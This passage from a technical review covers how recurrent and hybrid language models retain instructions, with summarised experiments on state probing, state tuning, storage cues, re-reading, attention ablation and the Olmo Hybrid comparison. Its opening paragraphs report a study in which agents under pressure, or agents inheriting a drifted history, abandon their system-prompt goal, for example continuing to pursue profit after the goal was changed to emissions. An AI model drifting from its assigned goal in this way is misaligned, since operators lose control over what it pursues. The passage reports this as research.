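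In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. With reasoning mode on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it, which resembles goal neglect.

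Some of what looks like drift may be confusion about the task. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently only when the prompt made clear that the money it had to invest included its current holdings. The effect of inheriting an earlier agent's history also depended on the setting. Most models recovered from that agent's drift when the task was to order patients in an emergency-room queue.

In another test, Menon and colleagues ran each model for 15 steps with a profit goal, then replaced that goal in the system prompt with an emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The pressure messages now favoured profit too, so the history was not the only influence. Still, a record of past actions can apparently keep a model pursuing a goal after the instruction has gone, much as earlier French output helps a model keep writing in French. Such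 a record would probably affect a recurrent model in the same way, but neither study included a model known to be recurrent.

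## How a recurrent state holds a task and selects what to store

In a purely recurrent model, a system prompt can affect later text only through the state or through what the model has already written under the prompt's influence. For a rule like "answer only in French", the state must hold something that changes how the model writes. For an instruction about the input, such as "flag any mention of prices", the state must also affect what the model stores from the text that follows.

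### Concepts that stay in the state

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) looked for recognisable concepts inside Mamba models. They estimated how a small change in each internal number would change the model's later output, averaged these estimates over 1,000 texts, and used the averages to translate internal numbers into a ranking of words. They applied the method to each layer's state and to the vector that each layer passes to the next for each token.

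One prompt required Mamba-2 to name what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The answer is Canada, and the prompt never mentions Seattle. In one middle layer, Seattle ranked first in the recurrent state from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the token vectors, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer during the phrase "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. The recurrent state apparently kept the concept while the token vectors carried other things. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, however, May appeared in the token vectors near the end but never in the recurrent state's top 100.

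On average, too, the state revealed intermediate concepts better than the token vectors did. Wang and Reid used six kinds of task with a known intermediate concept, and the state was better on all six for Mamba-2 and on four or five for three other Mamba models. Late in an 80-word list, about seven of the earlier words were readable in the states of Mamba and Mamba-2, compared with about two in the token vectors of the transformer Pythia. This doesn't mean that Pythia retained fewer words, because the method did not cover its key-value cache.

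It was harder to make a model use what was in its state. Wang and Reid inserted a concept into the state and prompted the model to name it. Mamba-3 named it in 49 of 101 trials, the hybrid Nemotron-3.5 in 93 of 99, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and the original Mamba in none. Questions that required reasoning from an inserted concept were harder still. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for a first name, the right answer is "Isaac", but edited models often wrote the new concept instead. One kind of edit to Mamba-3's state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials.

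### Tasks in the state

A state can also hold a task. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) had a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model read lists of worked examples, such as English words with their French translations or countries with their capitals, and saved its state after each list. States from the same task clustered together. After the model read two new examples, its state was usually most similar to a saved state from the same task.

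The clusters may partly reflect vocabulary, since translation lists contain French words and lists of capitals contain cities. Tasks that the model could not learn formed clusters too, so a cluster doesn't show that the state holds a usable rule.

Reusing the states gives better evidence. Averaging the current state with a saved state from the same task improved the model's answers, especially when it had seen few examples. In another trial, Pióro and colleagues blended a state from a list counting from one to fourteen with a state from the translation examples. The model continued with "quinze", French for fifteen, as if it were following both tasks at once. They had to weight the two states to get this result and did not measure how often it works.

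Paulo, Marshall and Belrose give an example very close to the French rule in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). They computed the difference between a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model's states after the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English". They then asked for a story about dogs and added half of this difference to the state just before the reply. The model wrote the story in French.

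A language rule can therefore exist as a pattern in the state, and adding that pattern once can be enough. Researchers who steer a model this way usually add a vector at every token. But the evidence here is a single example, with no document between the addition and the reply, and the French the model had already written would have helped it continue in French.

### Training the starting state

Recurrent models normally start from a state of zeros, which *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* describes as equivalent to having no previous text. When a model processes a system prompt, it replaces those zeros with a new state. For a purely recurrent model, a prompt is therefore one way to set the state, and training can also set it directly.

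Young (2026), in *S0 Tuning*, trained only the starting state of two hybrid models, leaving the weights unchanged. In Qwen3.5-4B, the starting state has 12.6 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model's parameter count. Training took about three minutes and used roughly 48 correct solutions to programming problems. On 84 other problems from the same benchmark, Qwen's success rate rose from 48.8% to 72.2%. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, reached 61.5%. On Falcon-H1, both methods raised the success rate from 40.5% to between 71% and 72%.

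The benefit was 4.8 and 2.8 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks and zero on a test of writing database queries. When Young scaled the starting state's numbers to about three times the best setting for Falcon-H1, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

Liu, Li and Lin (2025), in *State Tuning*, had already reported gains from training only the state of RWKV-7, including a rise from 69.1% to 76.0% on a general-knowledge exam. But with their basic method, scores on all four benchmarks rose by almost exactly 10% of their original values. Such different tests rarely improve this evenly, so I give these figures little weight.

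### Whether a starting state outlasts a prompt

A starting state fades by the same rules as anything added to the state later. A prompt instruction at token 50 goes through only 50 fewer steps of gating and overwriting than the starting state does, which makes little difference over 5,000 tokens.

Training could still give the starting state some advantage. It adjusts the state to improve the answer, which comes after the prompt, so it should favour components that the gates and later keys leave mostly intact. It could also make the state stronger than any that a prompt would produce. But because the state decays exponentially, a trace ten times as strong lasts only about 2,300 tokens longer at a gate of 0.999, and Falcon-H1's results show that a state that is too strong does harm.

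Young measured how much the trained state changed Qwen's predictions as the model read a programming problem. By the last token of the problem, this influence had fallen to 0.03%. Yet in one run, the trained state turned 27 failed solutions into correct ones, and 23 of those differed from the original at the first character. Young explains this by saying that a slight bias changes the first choice and the rest of the solution follows from it. This would require the model to have been almost equally likely to start in either of two ways, since its prediction at the last token of the problem determines how the solution begins.

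A faint trace of the French rule could work in the same way. If it makes the first word French, the rest of the answer may continue in French without it. After 5,000 tokens of English, however, French and English first words are unlikely to be close enough in probability for a faint trace to decide between them. Young's programming problems were short, usually a function's heading and a description. Both models were also hybrids, so their full-attention caches may have preserved some of the starting state's effect on the first tokens.

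Young also tested a variant that adds a trained correction to the state at every token. This raised the improvement on Qwen from 23.5 to 27.1 points in matched runs, but required extra computation throughout the text. The variant is more like repeating an instruction continually than giving it once. Testing whether a starting state outlasts a prompt would require comparing it with a written instruction after documents of increasing length.

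### Whether a cue changes what a model stores

In Park and Yang's experiments, the pretrained recurrent models mostly failed to select what to store based on an instruction. Park and Yang tested 15 models on lists of 1 to 512 invented biographies, each with a name, date of birth, nationality, phone number and other details. A biography took about 80 tokens, so 64 of them are about as long as the document in the running example. A question about one detail of one person followed the list. In some versions, a cue before the list indicated who or what the question would be about.

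When given 16 biographies without a cue, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and two other recurrent models recalled only 5–10% of the details. A good cue could let a model keep one biography and discard the others, but adding a cue changed recall by no more than a few percentage points. On shorter lists, a cue improved recall by at most about 13 points.

RWKV-7 was the only design that reliably responded to cues, and the benefit grew with model size. In the newest versions, naming the person in advance raised recall by up to 18 points with 2.9 billion parameters, 42 with 7.2 billion and 52 with 13.3 billion. The largest model's results for questions about person A show that it was still mostly matching text.

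| Cue before the list | Change in recall of A's details |
|---|---|
| A's full name, with a request to remember A | +46 points |
| A's full name, with a statement that the question will not be about A | +35 points |
| An exact detail from A's biography | up to +30 points |
| A's initials, A's decade of birth, or the type of detail the question will ask for | no improvement |
| The name of another person, B | no effect |

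Telling the model to ignore A therefore helped it recall A almost as much as telling it to remember A. Most of the benefit came from seeing the name earlier, whatever the sentence around it meant. An instruction such as "disregard the Henderson account" could make a recurrent model remember that account better. The model might still comply by not mentioning the account; Park and Yang tested only what it could recall when asked.

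They suggest that models learn this behaviour from ordinary text. Such text seldom indicates what a later question will be about, and it usually repeats the exact name when it refers back to something. Transformers have a related weakness. Their recall from long texts drops sharply when the question shares no words with the relevant passage.

### What further training changes

Park and Yang then fine-tuned the models on 12,000 lists with truthful cues. For one RWKV-7 model, recall with the person's name as a cue rose from 8% to 97% at 256 biographies, or about 20,000 tokens. Much of this was a general improvement in memory, since the model's recall without any cue also rose, from 13% to 84% at 64 biographies. Gated DeltaNet still recalled only 12–17% of the details without a cue, but with a name it recalled 84–93% on lists of up to 256 biographies. This looks more like selective storage,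 although Park and Yang did not examine what the fine-tuned models wrote to their states.

Fine-tuning made the models only slightly better at using a cue's meaning. The cue "Ignore A" still raised recall of A by 58 points in Gated DeltaNet and 42 in DeltaNet. The effect shrank to 9 points in the smaller of two fine-tuned RWKV-7 models and disappeared in the larger, which has 13.3 billion parameters. The larger model also gained 36 points from initials and 13 from broad hints such as a decade of birth. No model learned to use a cue about the type of detail, though such cues made up a sixth of the training examples.

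Learning what "ignore" means could help the models only a little during training. All the cues were truthful, so the question was never about the person to ignore. A model that stored that person's biography anyway wasted space on only one entry in the list.

Small models that Park and Yang trained from scratch learned to select much better. These models read up to ten cue words, then a list of random key-value pairs, then the questions. With 1,024 pairs, a four-layer RWKV-7 recalled 95% of the values the cues pointed to and 7.5% of the others. A transformer recalled every value with or without a cue.

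The cues mattered only when the state was too small to hold the list. At 128 pairs, they raised recall by 77 points in a model with a state of 8,192 numbers, 28 points with 16,384 numbers, and hardly at all with 65,536. When its training lists had at most 512 pairs, the model with the largest state barely learned to use cues, which raised its recall by at most 4 points. After training on lists of up to 1,024 pairs, they raised it by as much as 79. Spare room therefore removes the need to learn selection, much as Chen and colleagues found that models with spare room do not learn to forget. A large recurrent model trained mostly on short texts may never have needed to use an instruction to select what to store.

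The state transplants described earlier showed that the first layer of the four-layer model holds the cue. After the list, copying that layer's state into a run without the cue recovered none of the 128 answers tested, because the upper layers had not stored the right values. But replacing the first layer's state in a run with the cue also reduced recall to 7%, so the model apparently needed the cue again when it answered. An instruction that guides storage may therefore have to remain in the state until the model answers, even if the model has already stored the right material.

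Cues also made recall about the same at every position in the list. Without one, recall was worse for pairs near the beginning. Copying the slowly decaying half of the state from a run with the cue into a run without it carried over most of the improvement. A model can therefore learn to store what an instruction marks as important in the part of its state that decays most slowly.

### What a model stores without a precise cue

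If a model can't store every item and can't predict which ones it will need, it can store a pattern that the items share. Park and Yang gave small models a list of some of the pixels in a handwritten digit and trained them only to recall those pixels. RWKV-7 also learned to fill in the missing pixels with 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A transformer stayed at 50% because it could look up the given pixels and didn't need to learn the shapes of digits.

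The precision of the cue affected which kind of memory the models developed. In a similar task with blurred letters, a cue before the list pointed roughly or precisely to the pixel that the question would ask about. With a state of only 256 numbers, a separate program identified 97% of the letters reconstructed by models trained with rough cues. The figure was 11% for models trained with precise cues, because they could succeed by keeping only the pixels near the cue.

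These were tiny models working on images, and transformers with a restricted cache also learned to reconstruct letters. If the pattern holds for text, training with vague requests such as "I will ask you about this report" would encourage a recurrent model to keep the gist and lose the figures, while training with precise requests would encourage it to keep the figures instead.

### When the instruction takes effect too late

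Even when an instruction identifies exactly what matters, a model may not determine this early enough in its layers. In *Beyond State Capacity*, adding the word "target" before one person's entry in a phone book helped Mamba's gates. It more than doubled an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2's accuracy on long phone books, although the prompt had already named that person.

A simple classifier could tell the right entry from the others after one or two layers when the word "target" was present, but only after nearly ten when it was absent. The gates reflected the difference several layers later, after the token had already passed through some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number. When the researchers enlarged the gate values for only the ten digits of the right number, accuracy became nearly perfect. The model could evidently store the number, but the information about which number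 to store came too late.

Park and Yang's small RWKV-7 performed the same kind of selection with only four layers, so the delay isn't inevitable in recurrent models. Their task was easier, though, because each key was a single token rather than a multi-token name. *Beyond State Capacity* does not establish whether ordinary training or the design of the gates causes the delay. The results from training and fine-tuning suggest training is at least part of the cause.

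### Instruction order and re-reading

An instruction that comes after a document can't affect what the model stored on a first reading. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) studied this effect of order with a task in which a model reads two sets of items and must find the item they share.

Suppose one list has 1,000 customers and the other has ten people who owe money. If the ten come first, the model can keep those names and check each customer against them. If the customers come first, it must remember all 1,000, because any of them might be on the second list. The memory required therefore depends on the size of the first list. In the experiment, recurrent models with limited states were more accurate when the shorter list came first, and the difference was generally larger in models with smaller states. Putting an instruction before a long document is like putting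 the short list first.

Reading both lists twice removes the dependence on order, because the model can store the ten names on the first pass and check the customers against them on the second. Arora and colleagues proved that any recurrent model that solves the task in a fixed number of readings needs memory at least proportional to the size of the smaller set, and they constructed one that needs only this much memory with two readings.

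They then tested re-reading on six benchmarks that require finding information in a document. They gave each model the document and question, then repeated both before it answered. Average accuracy rose by 11 points across 16 recurrent models. A comparison of three models with the same number of parameters and training data showed that transformers benefited too. Based is a linear-attention model from the same research group.

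| Model, 1.3 billion parameters | Average accuracy, one reading | Two readings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8% | 57.8% | 10.0 points |
| Based | 40.3% | 51.8% | 11.5 points |
| Mamba | 34.7% | 46.5% | 11.8 points |

The gap between Mamba and the transformer narrowed only from 13.1 to 11.3 points, so limited memory can't explain most of the improvement. A transformer keeps the whole document in its cache after one reading, but it computes those entries before it sees the question. On the second reading, it can process the document with the question already in context. Recurrent models presumably benefit from this too, in addition to any benefit for storage.

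Re-reading takes relatively little compute for a recurrent model because its compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In one test on 32,768 tokens, two readings with Based took about a twelfth as long as one reading with full attention. Arora and colleagues also built a recurrent model that processes the prompt in both directions, so that what it stores from the beginning can depend on what comes later. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 49.5% across these benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for a transformer and 42.6% for Based. The gap with the transformer was wider on one test of extracting facts from 2,000-token documents, where the recurrent model scored 55.2% and the transformer 79.7%. Those documents were nearly twice as long as the text the recurrent model could process in both directions.

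Repeating the whole prompt has a simpler benefit for an instruction like "answer only in French". If the last copy of the instruction comes after the document, the recurrent state only has to hold it through very little text before the answer begins.

### Instructions about future input

Suppose a user writes "flag any mention of prices" and then pastes in the 5,000-token document. At roughly 36 numbers per token, the rate Lindqvist and Orvieto measured, storing the whole document would take about 180,000 numbers, more than one layer's state can hold in their models. If the document has 20 prices and each takes five tokens to record with its context, storing only these would take about 3,600 numbers. Selective storage therefore makes the task easy when the instruction comes first. A model that gets the instruction last can flag only the prices it happened to keep, and numbers in the text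 were among the details Mamba lost most often in Hossain and colleagues' reconstructions.

The evidence so far suggests that putting the instruction first would help current recurrent models less than this calculation implies. "Prices" describes a type of information. The closest cue in Park and Yang's tests gave the type of detail the question would ask for, and it had no effect even after fine-tuning. With 256 biographies, a name reduces what the model must store to one biography, while the type of detail reduces it only to about a sixth of the information. Even a model that selected perfectly would therefore gain less from the type of detail than from a name, but it should still have gained something on lists slightly too long for its state.

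Prices may be easier to select for storage than most categories because many of them have a currency symbol. A layer can respond to the symbol without using the instruction, much as Mamba-2 responded to the word "target". Complaints have no such marker, so a model told to "flag anything that sounds like a complaint" might work out what to store too late in its layers.

Since RWKV-7 responds to exact text, an instruction that lists likely strings, such as "£", "cost" and "per month", could work better than one that uses only the word "prices". Software could also insert a marker before each sentence that contains a currency symbol. Neither approach has been tested directly on this kind of instruction, and both fail when a price appears in an unexpected form, such as "it will set you back forty quid".

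The user can more safely supply the document one page at a time and ask for the prices on each page before moving on. The model then has to keep only the instruction and the current page, because the user already has the earlier results. Keeping a short instruction is easier than selecting what to store from a whole document, and the user can repeat the instruction with every page.

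## How hybrid models divide work between state and attention

A hybrid model stores an instruction such as "answer only in French" in two places. Its full-attention layers cache every token, and its recurrent layers blend the tokens into their states. Experiments that remove or swap one of the two stores suggest that trained hybrids use them for different purposes. One of these experiments used this exact instruction.

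### Layout and current models

Most hybrids repeat a group of several recurrent layers followed by one full-attention layer. Recent hybrids include IBM's Granite 4.0-H and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from October 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrids as the leading design among the best open-weight models (those anyone can download). Its examples include Kimi K3, from 2026, and the Nemotron, Qwen and MiniMax families.

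| Model | Type of recurrent layer | Recurrent layers per full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet variant | 3 |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | Linear attention with a fixed decay rate | 4 |
| Ling-2.6-flash | Linear attention with a fixed decay rate | 7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | Mamba-2 | 9 |

Falcon-H1 is an exception, since it runs attention and a state-space model side by side in every layer.

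Granite-4.0-H-Micro uses full attention in only four of its 40 layers, so its cache is about a tenth as large as it would be with full attention in every layer. It also runs faster on long texts. On one set of retrieval tests with 64,000-token texts, it took 13.5 hours, compared with 61.5 hours for its full-attention counterpart.

Even a very large number of recurrent layers can't always make up for a few missing full-attention layers. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) proved this in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* for a chain of lookups in which each result determines the next lookup, provided that the layers don't widen much as the text grows.

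The best order of layers is also unsettled. Bandarkar and colleagues converted a small transformer into hybrids with five different layouts, each with full attention in a quarter of the layers. The four layouts that began with a full-attention layer needed about 40% of the training data to match the final result of the usual layout, which begins with recurrent layers. The training runs were short and used text in 26 languages, so the advantage may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

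### How a few heads fetch an answer

Models rely on only a few attention heads to look things up in the context. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traces this process on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model must reply with the letter of the right option, so it has to both know the answer and find its letter in the prompt.

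Two kinds of head do this in turn. A gather head collects information from the tokens of each option, such as "B. Access Point", and stores it at the line break that ends the option. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the last token of the prompt gives most weight to the line break for the right option and retrieves the letter stored there.

To test how much depends on these heads, Bick and colleagues removed the later layers of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B and kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers. This reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU, but without either of the two heads it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Its score on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39% when heads were removed, so the heads contributed lookup rather than the knowledge itself.

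Recurrent models develop the same two kinds of head, but theirs are less precise and pick up neighbouring tokens. This explains part of their deficit on multiple-choice exams. When Bick and colleagues trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one by one, the model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Restoring the one Llama layer that contained the main aggregate heads raised the MMLU score to 50%. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

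In hybrid models, attention handles this last step. In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid built on Mamba-2, disabling nine attention heads at the final token cut the MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%.

A numbered list of rules in a system prompt resembles the options in a multiple-choice question, so a hybrid might gather the information in each rule into that rule's last token and use attention to fetch the rule that fits the customer's message. Bick and colleagues did not test rules, however. A standing rule like "answer only in French" also gives the model no comparable cue to look anything up.

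### Removing attention or recurrent layers

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention heads in three hybrids while the models answered questions about a fact hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of text. With every attention head off, accuracy fell to 0%. Giving the models the prompt twice did not help, although this had improved recurrent models in Arora and colleagues' tests. According to the abstract, keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the point at which one of the models, Jamba, fails.

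Without attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on a set of basic language tests but about 42 on MMLU. The larger drop would fit with MMLU depending on retrieving the letter of the correct answer. Other text also drew attention away from the hidden fact. When the smallest model could attend only to that fact while answering, its accuracy rose from 50% to 86%.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that retrieval can depend on a single recurrent layer. The models read eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and then had to give the value for one key. Removing the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to at most 5% in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H models, even though every attention layer was intact. This conflicts with Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

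These findings are compatible because the first layer helps retrieval without storing earlier text. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues replaced the first three recurrent layers with a linear formula that processes each token separately, without access to earlier text. Retrieval accuracy stayed at 100%. The first layers apparently put each token into a form that later layers can use, so removing them degrades the representations that attention searches.

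Later recurrent layers use their memory to hold the request. In Qwen3.5-9B, three of them come just before the attention layer that performs the lookup. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions and copied these layers' output at the last token from one prompt into the other. In 97–99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the prompt that the output was copied from. Copying only the three layers' states worked just as well, so the state determined which word to look up, and attention fetched the value. The lookup fails without either part, because attention carries it out and the recurrent layers supply a proper request and usable entries to search.

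Some models have a backup way of handling the request. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three layers before one of Qwen3.5-9B's attention layers, that attention layer mostly stopped attending to the right entry, but later attention layers still retrieved the answer. Removing the equivalent layers reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a one-billion-parameter Granite model.

In some hybrids, the recurrent state can also supply a fact directly. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave models stories, such as one where a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball was. They then replaced the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with states from a version of the story that put Alice in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" relative to the alternatives by 1.3 to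 2.7.

The replacement rarely changed the model's first choice, because attention had already favoured "garden" strongly. A test that counts only correct answers could therefore miss this weaker form of recall. Or the recurrent layers in Michalak and Abreu's models may have had no such recall, since three of Kale and colleagues' seven hybrids showed no effect.

### How reasoning training can damage recall

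Long-range recall in a hybrid depends on a few attention layers, so a small change to them can greatly weaken it. Developers often fine-tune models on step-by-step solutions to improve their reasoning. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, did this with four hybrids converted from transformers and found that it often damaged long-range recall. HypeNet-9B's accuracy at finding a hidden item fell from 67.2% to 9.4% at 256,000 tokens but rose from 64.2% to 89% at 32,000 tokens, so the model had not become worse at retrieval in general.

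Their explanation is that each step in a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it. In a simplified model of such text, the training signal for the match between two tokens falls at least exponentially with the distance between them. Training therefore adjusts the query and key weights, which determine how much attention each token receives, mainly to suit nearby text. The value weights, which determine what information is taken from those tokens, get a useful signal from every position. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues also saw the signal decay with distance in ordinary pretraining.

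The repair requires no training. Zhou and colleagues restored the query and key weights of the full-attention layers to their values before fine-tuning and left everything else unchanged. The table shows accuracy on a harder version of the test, also with 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Before reasoning training | After reasoning training | After restoring the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 40.6% | 27.8% | 34.0% |
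| HypeNet-2B | 23.4% | 10.6% | 30.2% |
| HypeNet-5B | 75.2% | 65.4% | 76.4% |
| HypeNet-9B | 52.0% | 22.8% | 42.6% |

On the easier test, HypeNet-9B recovered only from 9.4% to 19.6%. The repair lowered its score on a mathematics benchmark by about two points, a small part of its earlier gain. Restoring the value weights in HypeNet-2B lowered recall further, which supports the view that the damage affects which positions attention selects.

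After ordinary instruction training, HypeNet-9B's accuracy on the easier test at 256,000 tokens instead rose from 67.2% to 78.4%, and its score on a test of following instructions nearly doubled. It is unclear whether reasoning training makes hybrids lose distant instructions, because the long-range tests covered only retrieval. They also began at 32,000 tokens, so they give little information about an instruction 5,000 tokens back. Zhou and colleagues also did not fine-tune hybrids trained from scratch, such as Qwen3.5.

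### An exact memory for surprising tokens

A designer can give each recurrent layer a small cache instead of adding full-attention layers. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, July 2026) adds a cache of 64 exact key-value pairs to each layer of a Gated DeltaNet model. The cache does not grow with the text, so the layer must select which tokens to keep.

It chooses the tokens that changed the state most. Under the delta rule, with keys of length 1, the size of that change is

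β_t ‖v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t‖

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the later item's value differed by (−0.6, 1) from what the state returned, so the item would score about 1.17 at full writing strength. An exact repeat of that item would score 0, because the state would already return its value. The layer therefore uses its exact storage for tokens whose values the state predicted badly and whose writing strength is high.

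How much weight the layer can give one cache entry depends on the length of its query and key vectors. When these have length 1, the match scores are so close together that a perfectly matching entry would get only about 3.5% of the weight among 64 entries. Cui lengthened the vectors used for reading the cache, which raises the best match score from about 0.8 to 11. If the other 63 entries score zero, the matching entry then gets 99.9% of the weight.

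Cui trained models with 340 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could find an item hidden in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the model with the new cache found the item 58% of the time, compared with 14% for the same model without a cache and 24% for a version that cached the most recent tokens. On extracting facts from documents, the new design improved accuracy from 11.7% to 20.1%, still far below a transformer's 46.1%. These results come from single training runs on small models.

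Cui did not test instructions, but an instruction at the start of the text would have an advantage in this design. The state is empty when the instruction arrives, so it returns nothing and the layer scores each value as entirely new. But the scores don't change afterwards, and later tokens with higher scores replace earlier ones. To stay in a layer's cache through the 5,000-token document, a token of the French rule would have to rank among the top 1.3% or so. Unusual names and numbers could easily score higher than the common words of the rule, because the score measures how surprising a token is, not how much it will matter later.

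### Naming a rule and following it

Experiments so far suggest that a hybrid retrieves the exact wording of an instruction through attention, while the recurrent state could carry the instruction's general effect. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They gave nine hybrids a short context, such as "Answer only in French", then deleted either the key-value cache or the recurrent state before asking a question in another language. All the layers stayed in place and processed the question normally. In separate trials, the context was a small dictionary and the models were asked for one entry.

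| Model | Language rule followed, both stores | State only | Cache only | Dictionary lookup, cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 70% | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 83% | 8% | 99% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 94% | 77% | 0% | 94% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 97% | 72% | 1% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 94% | 79% | 1% | 64% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 96% | 41% | 25% | 85% |

With only the state, every model scored 0% on the dictionary, even when the dictionary was short and should easily have fitted. But most models still followed the language rule more than half the time. With only the cache, the pattern reversed. When asked, Qwen3.5-9B could name the required language in English 90% of the time, but it followed the rule on only 1% of ordinary questions. Qwen3.5-4B could name the language 50% of the time, and Falcon-H1-34B 35%.

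Deleting the cache or the state puts a model in a condition that did not occur in training, which could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language rule, so the cache might contain a rule to answer in German and the state a rule to answer in French. In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, every answer took its dictionary value from the cache and its language from the state. The division was weaker in Falcon-H1-34B, where about 72% of answers fitted this pattern.

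This result is the strongest evidence so far that a recurrent state can make a model follow an instruction whose wording it can't retrieve. It agrees with Paulo and colleagues' single example, in which changing an RWKV model's state produced a story in French. Attention can also carry a language rule, since transformers follow such rules using only a cache. These hybrids had both a state and a cache during training, and apparently learned to rely on the state for this.

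The division is also less clear for other instructions. When the context told the model to play a character such as a pirate, the state alone usually preserved the style better than the cache alone. In the two largest Falcon-H1 models, the cache did slightly better, though neither store worked well on its own.

The state keeps something closer to the gist of a text than to its exact words. With only its state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly reported that a related word had been on a list in 87% of trials, for example "sleep" after a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream". It made this mistake with unrelated words only 10% of the time, and it never made the mistake with only its cache. If the model had to rely on its state to follow a rule banning ten particular words, it would probably confuse them with related words, but it might still follow a ban on a whole topic.

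In these experiments, the question came right after a short context, so they don't show what happens to the French rule after 5,000 tokens of English. If the state controls the language of the answer, a hybrid could lose the rule through decay or interference while its cache still held every word. The attention layers might prevent this. At each token in the document, they can retrieve the rule and pass it to the recurrent layers above, which could then write it into their states again. Repeating the deletion test with a long document between the rule and the question would show whether this happens.

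If the state loses the rule, asking the model to restate its instructions before it answers might help. Attention could retrieve the wording from the cache, and the recurrent layers would then process the rule again as recent text.

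## Instruction following in matched and released models

Deleting a hybrid's cache or state shows which of the two holds a rule, but not whether a transformer would have followed the rule better. Testing that requires two models that differ only in architecture. The closest pair at a realistic size is Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and Olmo Hybrid, which the institute described in April 2026.

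### How closely the Olmo models match

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a hybrid model with about 7 billion parameters, like Olmo 3, on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same recipe. Every fourth layer in both models uses full attention, so the comparison is between the layers that supplement it. In Olmo 3, these are sliding-window layers, which give each token exact access to only the latest 4,096 tokens. In Olmo Hybrid, they are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a longer but compressed memory.

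In the running example, the French rule is 5,000 tokens back when the answer begins, outside the windows of three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers. Those layers can't read the rule directly and depend on what other layers or later tokens pass on. In Olmo Hybrid, the corresponding layers could still hold a trace of the rule in their states.

Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. It also did better than Olmo 3 on long texts in RULER, a set of synthetic tests that mostly involve retrieval.

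| Model and method of adapting it to long texts | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, standard method | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, same method | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, position encoding removed | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The 14.1-point gain that Merrill and colleagues highlight at 64,000 tokens combines the effects of the recurrent layers and a newer method of adapting the model to long texts. When both models use the same adaptation method, the gain is 6 points. Olmo 3 is ahead at 4,000 tokens, where its attention windows cover the whole text, and behind from 8,000 on. Merrill and colleagues credit the recurrent layers, but Olmo 3's limited windows could also explain this pattern, and a transformer with full attention in every layer might not have fallen behind.

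### Scores on short instruction tests

Merrill and colleagues then applied part of Olmo 3's post-training to the hybrid. The first stage trained it on long worked reasoning, the second on direct answers, and the third on pairs of better and worse answers. Both models used the same data in the last two stages, but the hybrid's first stage included some additional data.

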